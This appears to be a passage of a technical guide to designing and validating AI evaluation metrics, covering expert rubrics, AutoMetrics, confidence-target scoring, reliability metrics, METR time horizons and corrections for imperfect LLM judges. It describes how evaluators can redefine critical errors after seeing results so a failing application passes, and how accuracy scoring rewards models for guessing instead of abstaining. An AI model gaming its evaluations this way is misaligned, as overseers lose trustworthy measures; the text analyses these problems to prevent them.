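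Patients may point out burdens that specialists overlook. For example, an unnecessary colonoscopy involves unpleasant preparation and perhaps a day off work, and these burdens affect how bad it is to recommend one too early. Wallach and colleagues warn that people may feel excluded if they get a say only when evaluators check a finished definition, so the hospital should involve patients while it is still choosing which facts to consider.

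One way to collect experts' views is the content validity ratio, which Aich and colleagues took from personnel psychology. If $n_e$ of $N$ experts call a fact essential, then

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

If eight of ten specialists call tissue type essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6. It is 1 if everyone calls the fact essential, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. A single specialist who disagrees may know about a rare danger, so it is worth asking for reasons as well as votes. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, physicians review the criteria independently and settle any differences in writing before the team freezes the rubric.

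People often find it hard to name a weight but easy to choose between two outcomes. If specialists consider one wrong polyp location as bad as two missing minor details, the location should have twice the weight of a minor detail. The research field of metric elicitation develops this idea by inferring a formula from people's choices. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) requires the formula to be bounded and monotonic, which rules out some unreasonable results.

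### Building metrics automatically with AutoMetrics

Experts' time is scarce, so some researchers try to derive metrics from a small number of ratings. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe a system that needs a description of the task and fewer than 100 human judgements, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate criteria and turns them into 17 LLM judges.
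2. The system searches these and a bank of 48 existing metrics for the most relevant, and by default keeps 30.
3. It scores the rated outputs with each of the 30 and uses regression to find the weighted combination that best predicts the human ratings. It usually keeps the five metrics with the most weight, then drops any newly written one that counts against quality.
4. It produces a report with the weights and correlations, so that people can inspect the result.

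The regression method, partial least squares, suits cases with many overlapping metrics and few ratings. It puts the metrics on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that varies most closely with the ratings.

Ryan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's correlation, which compares how the metric and people order pairs of outputs. It is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They ran AutoMetrics with two language models and compared it with an ordinary LLM judge using the same model:

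| Task | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | LLM judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.272 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.259 |
| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.161 |
| Code completion | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Travel planning | 0.365 | 0.276 | −0.034 | 0.199 |

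AutoMetrics beat the ordinary judge in nine of the ten comparisons, but the correlations are modest. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.316 means that the metric orders about 66% of pairs as people do, where chance would give 50%. The failure on travel planning shows that the result can depend on the model. That task had only 37 training examples, and in tests on three larger data sets the results levelled off at about 80 examples.

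AutoMetrics was better at detecting outputs that a language model had deliberately made worse, giving a lower score to 81.0–97.8% of them on three of the tasks. Ryan and colleagues also used it to improve an airline service agent, which then completed 72% of 25 test tasks, up from 60%. An agent improved using the true results completed 68%, and the gap between the two improved agents could easily be due to chance.

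With so few ratings, a metric can match them by coincidence, so Ryan and colleagues recommend that experts remove any that do. The chosen metrics also perform worse when run on a different language model, so the auditor has to derive them again after changing models.

If 7% of a hospital's summaries contain a critical error, 80 rated summaries would include only five or six of these, too few for the regression to estimate how much such errors matter. The resulting metric is also a weighted sum, so high scores on other qualities can offset a wrong polyp count. AutoMetrics could still suggest criteria that the specialists forgot, but clinicians should set the gates.

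### Comparability and the temptation to flatter

Critics of bespoke metrics object that nobody can compare the results with those of other systems, and that whoever derives the metric can choose one that makes the system look good. The second would be easy in the hospital's case. Suppose the 14 critical errors in the 200 reports are six wrong polyp counts, five wrong sizes and three wrong tissue types, and the hospital accepts critical errors in at most 5% of reports. The application fails at 7%. If someone then decides that wrong sizes aren't critical, the rate falls to 9 in 200, or 4.5%, and the application passes.

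The auditor can prevent this by fixing the facts, weights, gates and threshold before seeing any results. Pilot tests should use separate reports. Publishing a dated version lets others check that nothing has changed. However, a developer who already knows that the application misreads sizes could argue from the start that size is unimportant. Fixing the definition early works only if people without a stake in the result make and explain the choices.

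To allow comparisons, the auditor can report a standard metric for the same summaries, which for the hospital could be PDSQI-9. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested several ways of having language models apply PDSQI-9, which could reduce the cost. Thomas and colleagues suggest aiming for a moderate correlation between a new metric and a trusted older one. A very low correlation may mean the new metric is measuring the wrong thing, and a very high one means it adds nothing.

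Sharing a core set of criteria also makes some results comparable. *CLR-voyance* has rubric writers use any of 34 existing criteria that apply and write new ones as needed. Hospitals could likewise agree on a few critical facts, add their own, and report the error rate for the shared facts separately. They still couldn't compare their overall rates, because a hospital with more critical facts on its list would tend to find more critical errors.

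If the results show that the specialists left a critical fact out of the definition, the auditor should add it, even though the definition was already set, then publish the results under both the old and new definitions and explain the change.

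## Three metrics made because older ones missed something

Evaluators usually compare language models and agents by accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer, whether an agent would succeed again on the same task, or how hard the tasks were. Researchers have derived a separate metric for each.

### Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions

Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 5% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.05 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so it should always guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this for any scoring rule of this kind, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer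 only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Accuracy would give it the same score as a model that answered "I don't know" all three times.

Their alternative sets a confidence target $t$. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score of answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

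The expected score is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At a target of 0.75, a guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. One gets 63 right and 7 wrong, and abstains on 30. The other answers all 100, and gets 72 right and 28 wrong.

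| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 63 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 42 | −12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −180 |

The bold model scores best only if the target is below 0.3. At a target of 0.9, even the cautious model does no better than one that answers "I don't know" to everything.

Exams have long used penalties like this, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have used them too, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target, so that a model can adjust to it and one model may be best at every target. Without a stated target, the best model depends on an unannounced penalty, and developers are unlikely to agree on what that penalty should be.

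An auditor can test whether a model adjusts by running the same questions with different targets. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions at a target of 0.5 and gets 128 right, then answers 90 at a target of 0.9 and gets 86 right. It has become more selective, and its accuracy on the questions it answers has risen from 80% to about 96%. A model that answers 180 questions both times has not adjusted. Kalai and colleagues leave open how well existing models would do on this test. They offer a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but they haven't shown that the new scoring would reduce hallucinations.

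Kalai and colleagues argue that a separate hallucination benchmark would not be enough, because a model that improved on it by abstaining would lose points on nearly all the others. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the major benchmarks to change their own scoring. Giving models a search tool wouldn't remove the problem, since the scoring would still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

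The rule's inventors acknowledge its weaknesses. It counts all errors as equally bad. It works better for short factual questions than for a biography or medical summary, which may contain one false statement among 30 true ones. It also doesn't account for other ways of expressing uncertainty, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking the user what they meant.

An auditor can recalculate the score for any target without waiting for benchmarks to change, if the published results separate wrong answers from abstentions. However, a model told about the penalty might have answered differently.

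Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base a general benchmark's penalty on real harm, because harm varies with the application and the user. An auditor of a single application can do this more easily. The colonoscopy application, for instance, could leave a polyp's size blank and refer the report to a specialist. If clinicians consider a wrong size nine times as harmful as a right one is useful, the target should be 0.9. The auditor should also report how many sizes the application leaves blank, for the same reason that Changi Airport measured over-refusal.

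### Success in every run

The pass@k metric, which needs only one success in $k$ attempts, doesn't suit an agent that has to succeed every time. The stricter pass^k counts a task only if all $k$ attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k$$

With a 90% success rate and eight runs, pass@8 is almost 100% and pass^8 is 43%.

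Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly on these metrics. For example, agent X might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent Y might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Success in all eight runs | 43% | 90% |

Agent Y is much easier to manage because its operator can find the tasks it fails on and give them to a person, whereas Agent X could fail on any task.

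An auditor can estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by calculating how often $k$ of them, picked at random, would all be successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for $k = 2$ is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, but this method gives slightly high estimates on average. The auditor can't estimate pass^k for $k = 8$ from five runs without assuming that the runs are independent.

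### The Princeton reliability metrics

Repeated success is only part of what people mean by a reliable agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control to derive 12 metrics in four groups. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. "Reliability" here describes the agent, not the measure used to assess it.

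| Group | What the evaluator does | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeats each task under the same conditions | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Adds tool failures, changes data formats or rewords the instructions | Accuracy under each change, divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is | Calibration; AUROC; 1 minus the Brier score |
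| Safety | Has an LLM judge look for broken rules in the record of each run | Share of tasks with no violation; 1 minus the average severity of violations |

Outcome consistency shows how the metrics separate reliability from accuracy. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the agent's success rate on task $i$ over several runs and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_i - 1)^2$$

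A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time contributes 0. An agent that approves the same refund request in three of five runs gets (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 for that task. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but in a small number of runs its successes and failures often split unevenly by chance, so it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.1 with ten. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of runs.

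The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier-based metric. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of the average, which could conceal a rare catastrophe. But their safety score can also conceal severe violations. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks. An auditor should report the number of severe violations separately.

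### What the Princeton group found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the format of the data the agents received.

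Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

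Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Recent models were better calibrated, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at separating successes from failures. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund.

Errors in a benchmark can distort these metrics. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found that almost every agent had better predictability on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

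Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also consistent, but they argue that reliability needs its own metrics because current models are far from perfect and two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one, so they let users drop or reweight the metrics that don't fit their purpose. That is reasonable, but it makes the overall score less useful for comparing agents, and it allows a developer to drop the metrics on which its agent does badly.

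The evidence is good enough to show that accuracy is a poor guide to reliability, but it is weaker for ranking particular models. Each of the 26 τ-bench tasks makes up almost 4% of the set. The group tried only one software setup for the agents on each benchmark, and an LLM judge scored safety. They ran the models at the least random setting where possible, so agents running on other settings may be less consistent. Readers found a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation given in an earlier version of the paper, so the latest version is the better source for those scores.

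The group sent its findings to NIST in March 2026, in response to the draft guidance on benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make reliability an evaluation objective alongside capability. The draft discusses the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the group wants NIST to require repeated runs. It also wants evaluators to report how much results vary on each task and whether a person will check the agent's work, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. It isn't clear how much of this the final version will include.

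Other researchers have started to extend the framework. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) builds on the four groups and adds recoverability and governability for systems that have a memory or act on the outside world. Recoverability is roughly whether the system can get back on track after a failure, and governability is roughly whether people can keep it under control. The paper also warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks and the judge.

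### METR's time horizon

A score of 70% on a benchmark doesn't show what kind of work a model can do. Benchmark scores also can't put very different models on one scale, because a test that challenges the newest model is far too hard for an old one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, addressed both problems with a metric in units of human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

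METR first has skilled professionals attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve. If $p(m)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people $m$ minutes, then

$$\ln\frac{p(m)}{1-p(m)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 m$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when that chance is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

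OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 would succeed about 36% of the time. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, which helps explain why METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

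The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean two hours of work by the agent. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length, and the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This puts it somewhere between agents X and Y in the earlier example, which the horizon alone doesn't show.

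### How the time horizon has changed since 2025

The original study used 170 tasks and 12 models released from 2019 onwards. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold each year.

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so the best models were running out of difficult ones. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 earlier models, mostly within the old confidence intervals. But *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models measured on both versions and finds a slope of 1.2 between new and old horizons on a logarithmic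 scale (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Joining old results to new ones without a correction could therefore make progress look faster than it was.

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for version 1.1 too, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a revision on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

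Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the revision also includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton metrics, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

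### What the tasks and human times leave uncertain

METR's main suite consists mostly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that agents' results drop substantially when someone judges the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. Horizons also vary widely between fields. A 16-hour horizon on this suite therefore doesn't show that an agent can do two days of an experienced employee's work.

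*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated benchmark horizons at 80% success with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, they were extrapolated from another index of AI capability, not measured by METR. The gaps are a good reason to distrust such extrapolations, and they fit METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

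The human times are uncertain as well. About four people typically attempted each task in version 1.1, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times, so it used an expert's estimate. There are few very long tasks, and their times are more often estimates. METR thinks its times are generally too long, because the people it hires know less about each project than someone who works on it every day.

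Leaving out failed attempts pushes the times in the other direction. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in two hours, one finishes in three, and two give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 2.4 hours, although a typical person would need longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

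A given increase in time horizon may also mean a bigger improvement in one part of the scale than in another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. It found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures used, with the largest gains for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

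*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a temperature scale does. This is more of a problem for claims about how big an improvement is than for claims about which model is better. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend publishing the horizons alongside a plot of human time against difficulty for AI, so readers can see where the scale is uneven.

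A time horizon means little if tasks that take people longer aren't also harder for the system, and checking this matters even more outside software. When METR tried the method on video understanding, human time was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

An auditor could use the method with a measure of difficulty other than time, such as the number of polyps in a report for the colonoscopy application. The auditor would first have to confirm that reports with more polyps are harder for the application. They could then fit a curve to find the number of polyps up to which the application gets every key fact right at least 95% of the time. Specialists would need to check only the reports with more polyps than that.

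### What the three derivations share

For all three metrics, the researchers kept questions or tasks that a scorer can mark as right or wrong, then recorded something that accuracy ignores. They also had to choose a setting for each metric, and that choice can change how systems rank.

| Metric | What it adds to accuracy | Setting to choose | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a confidence target | The difference between an error and an abstention | The target | How serious each error is; partly correct answers |
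| Success in all runs and the Princeton metrics | Variation between runs and conditions; confidence; broken rules | The number of runs, the changes to test and the weights | Deliberate attacks; failures too rare to appear in a few runs |
| Time horizon | How long each task takes people | The success rate, usually 50% or 80% | Work that needs judgement or background knowledge; consistency on a given task |

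All three metrics still depend on the original scoring, and they can magnify its mistakes. If a scorer marks a right answer as wrong, the system loses 1 point under plain accuracy but 10 points at a confidence target of 0.9, since it gets −9 instead of 1. A task that a bug makes impossible gets a perfect outcome consistency of 1, because the agent fails it every time. If such a task is one of the few very long ones in METR's suite, it can also noticeably shorten the best models' time horizons.

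## Testing a metric before and during use

A scorer's mistakes carry over into any metric that depends on it, so an auditor should test a metric before relying on the results. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a metric that fails those isn't worth testing further. Repeating a measurement may take a few hours, and deliberately damaging some outputs takes perhaps a day. Comparing the metric with other measures usually requires extra ratings, and comparing it with real outcomes can take months.

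### Repeating the measurement

The auditor first runs the same scorer twice on the same outputs. Suppose an LLM judge flags 20 of 200 summaries on Monday and 22 on Tuesday. The two rates, 10% and 11%, are almost the same, but the judge flagged 28 summaries at least once and only 14 of them both times. The judge may be reliable enough to estimate the overall rate, but not to decide which summaries a specialist should read.

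When a judge scores many outputs in one batch, one label may also influence the next. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) fits a statistical model of this effect and checks it on 100 new batches in shuffled order. The model's 95% intervals covered 34 of the 36 probabilities tested, so the effect seems predictable enough to plan for. An auditor can shuffle the batch several times and average the scores, or have the judge score each output separately.

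Next, a different scorer rates the same outputs. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 of which reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. It proposes a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed, and at least 0.67 for exploratory work. If the scorer is a fixed rule, rerunning it gives the same answer every time, so a person has to check a sample of its decisions.

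It also helps to count how many labels would have to change to alter the conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), two LLM raters gave similar estimates of the differences between test conditions, but changing seven of 600 labels would have reduced one of those differences to zero. The hospital's application had critical errors in 14 of 200 summaries (7%), above the 5% limit. It would have passed if scorers had found no critical errors in four of those 14.

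### Damaging outputs by known amounts

An output's score should fall when an auditor removes part of a good output, and stay about the same when the auditor only rewords it. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested seven metrics this way in *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, using workflows, which are ordered lists of steps for tasks such as handling a customer complaint. The researchers had language models delete, merge or reword 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps in 4,973 reference workflows, which produced 44,757 altered versions.

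The table gives the average scores of five of the metrics for deletion and rewording:

| Metric | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 10% reworded | 30% reworded | 50% reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 (matching steps and links) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
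| Kendall's correlation (order of steps) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

BLEU gave about the same score when half the steps were harmlessly reworded as when 30% of them were deleted. BERTScore rose when more steps were missing, because this version compared the two lists from the top and stopped at the end of the shorter one. The LLM judge correctly ignored rewording but barely distinguished 30% damage from 50%.

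A metric with sensible averages can still give poor warnings about individual outputs. Kanda and colleagues suggest an alert when Graph F1 falls below 0.75, which is close to the average score for workflows with 30% of their steps deleted. That alert missed 41.6% of those workflows and went off for 20.8% of workflows with half their steps reworded. A team that fears outages can raise the threshold, but this will cause more false alarms.

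The percentages are approximate. The median workflow had six steps, so deleting "10%" meant removing one step, or about 17%. The study didn't run the workflows, so it can't show whether a lower score means more failures in use. It also didn't test added steps or steps in the wrong order.

For the colonoscopy application, the auditor could take 50 specialist-approved summaries and delete one, three or five of the ten checklist facts, leaving the critical ones in place. Completeness should fall to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Changing the number of polyps should reduce the score $S$ to zero, and changing "12 mm" to "1.2 cm" should have no effect.

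### Changing what the output is compared with

An auditor can test a metric that compares an output with other documents by changing those documents. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) does this with ten systems that assess how novel a scientific paper is. Nobody knows a paper's true novelty, but it is often clear which way the score should move when the comparison papers change. Under Liu and Zhai's three axioms, a paper's novelty score should fall when the comparison papers cover more of its content, rise when they are less relevant to it, and fall when they are more recent.

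They sampled 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research and compared each with earlier papers on the same subject. They then altered the comparison set and recorded how often the score moved the right way, counting no change as a failure. These are the results for four of the systems:

| Change to the comparison papers | Distance to the nearest paper | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
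|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Spread a quarter of its claims, reworded, among other papers | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Replace them with papers from a distant field | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Use papers published later instead of the most recent earlier ones | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

The nearest-paper metric measures how similar the closest text is, while the other three use language models. Liu and Zhai ran the AI Scientist judge on only three of the ten areas. The nearest-paper metric was the best at finding copies, but no system handled later papers reliably.

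RAG-Novelty did badly here, yet it would have looked best in a conventional validation. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with conference reviewers' ratings of technical novelty, while no other system got above 0.18. But the reviewers' ratings were closely tied to whether the conference accepted the paper, and among accepted papers alone the correlation disappeared. The original correlation also barely changed, to 0.68, when Liu and Zhai gave the system material retrieved for a different, random paper. RAG-Novelty was probably scoring a paper's general quality from its title and abstract. Agreement with human ratings is weak evidence when the ratings mix the property of interest with something else.

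Passing these tests doesn't prove that a metric is good, and Liu and Zhai treat the axioms only as necessary conditions. They also collected 197 real cases in which a reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper. Adding the earlier paper lowered the nearest-paper metric's score in only 25% of these cases.

The same approach works for the hospital's measure of unsupported advice. The auditor leaves an approved summary unchanged and deletes the sentence in the source report that justifies one piece of advice. The LLM judge should now flag that advice. If it doesn't, it may be relying on its own medical knowledge instead of the report.

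### Comparing with other measures and real outcomes

*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, recommends basing checks of convergent and discriminant validity on theory. No single correlation shows that a measure is valid, but each one rules out some alternatives. For the hospital, $S$ should correlate more strongly with specialists' ratings of accuracy than with their ratings of writing style. The auditor should write down such predictions before seeing the data, since almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards. A prediction can also fail because the theory is wrong, even if the measure is valid.

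Real outcomes are the most convincing test of a metric. Suppose doctors use 1,000 summaries and specialists later review the intervals the doctors chose. If the doctors chose wrongly in 20 of the 100 cases where $S$ was zero (20%) and in 9 of the other 900 (1%), the gate picks out summaries that lead to bad decisions. If the rates were instead 2% and 1%, the specialists should reconsider which facts are critical.

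That comparison tests the metric, but the hospital would need a randomised trial to learn whether the application improves doctors' decisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines and describes problems peculiar to AI, such as the developer updating the model halfway through or people in the control group using AI without permission. Participants may also share what they learn, in which case it is better to randomise whole clinics than individual doctors. The result applies to the version and the kind of user in the trial, so the hospital should keep the same version throughout and record which one it used.

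### Correcting for an imperfect LLM judge

If an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the failure rate it reports. Let $r$ be the reported failure rate, $q_1$ the share of failures that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of good outputs that it passes (its specificity). As with attack success rates, $r$ mixes real failures with false alarms. Solving the same formula for the true failure rate $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

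$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures, passes 95% of good outputs and reports a failure rate of 10%. The estimated true failure rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. At that rate, 1,000 outputs would include about 67 failures. The judge would flag about 53 of those and about 47 of the 933 good outputs, for a total of 100, which matches the reported 10%.

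The correction depends on three assumptions. The human labels used to measure the judge's errors must be correct. The judge must do better than chance, meaning $q_1 + q_0$ is greater than 1. Its sensitivity and specificity must be the same on the outputs under audit as on the labelled ones.

The correction adds uncertainty, because the auditor only has estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance for $n$ judged outputs. Here $m_1$ is the number of failures and $m_0$ the number of good outputs that people have labelled:

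$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}$$

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 outputs, and specialists label a separate random sample of 215, of which 15 are failures and 200 are good. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 11.5%. If the auditor treated the judge's error rates as exact, the interval would appear to run from 4.2% to 9.1%. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, because false alarms among the many good outputs affect the result most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then choosing more to reduce the larger source of uncertainty.

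In this example the specialists' labels alone would give 15/215, or 7.0%, with an interval from about 3.6% to 10.4%. That is narrower than the corrected interval, so the judge has added nothing. An auditor should make this comparison before paying for a judge. Another method, PPI++, starts from the rate in the human labels and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the two sets:

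$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{judged}} - r_{\text{labelled}})$$

The factor $\lambda$ is chosen to minimize the variance. Here the interval would be about 2.8 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 3.4 for the human labels alone.

### When the correction fails

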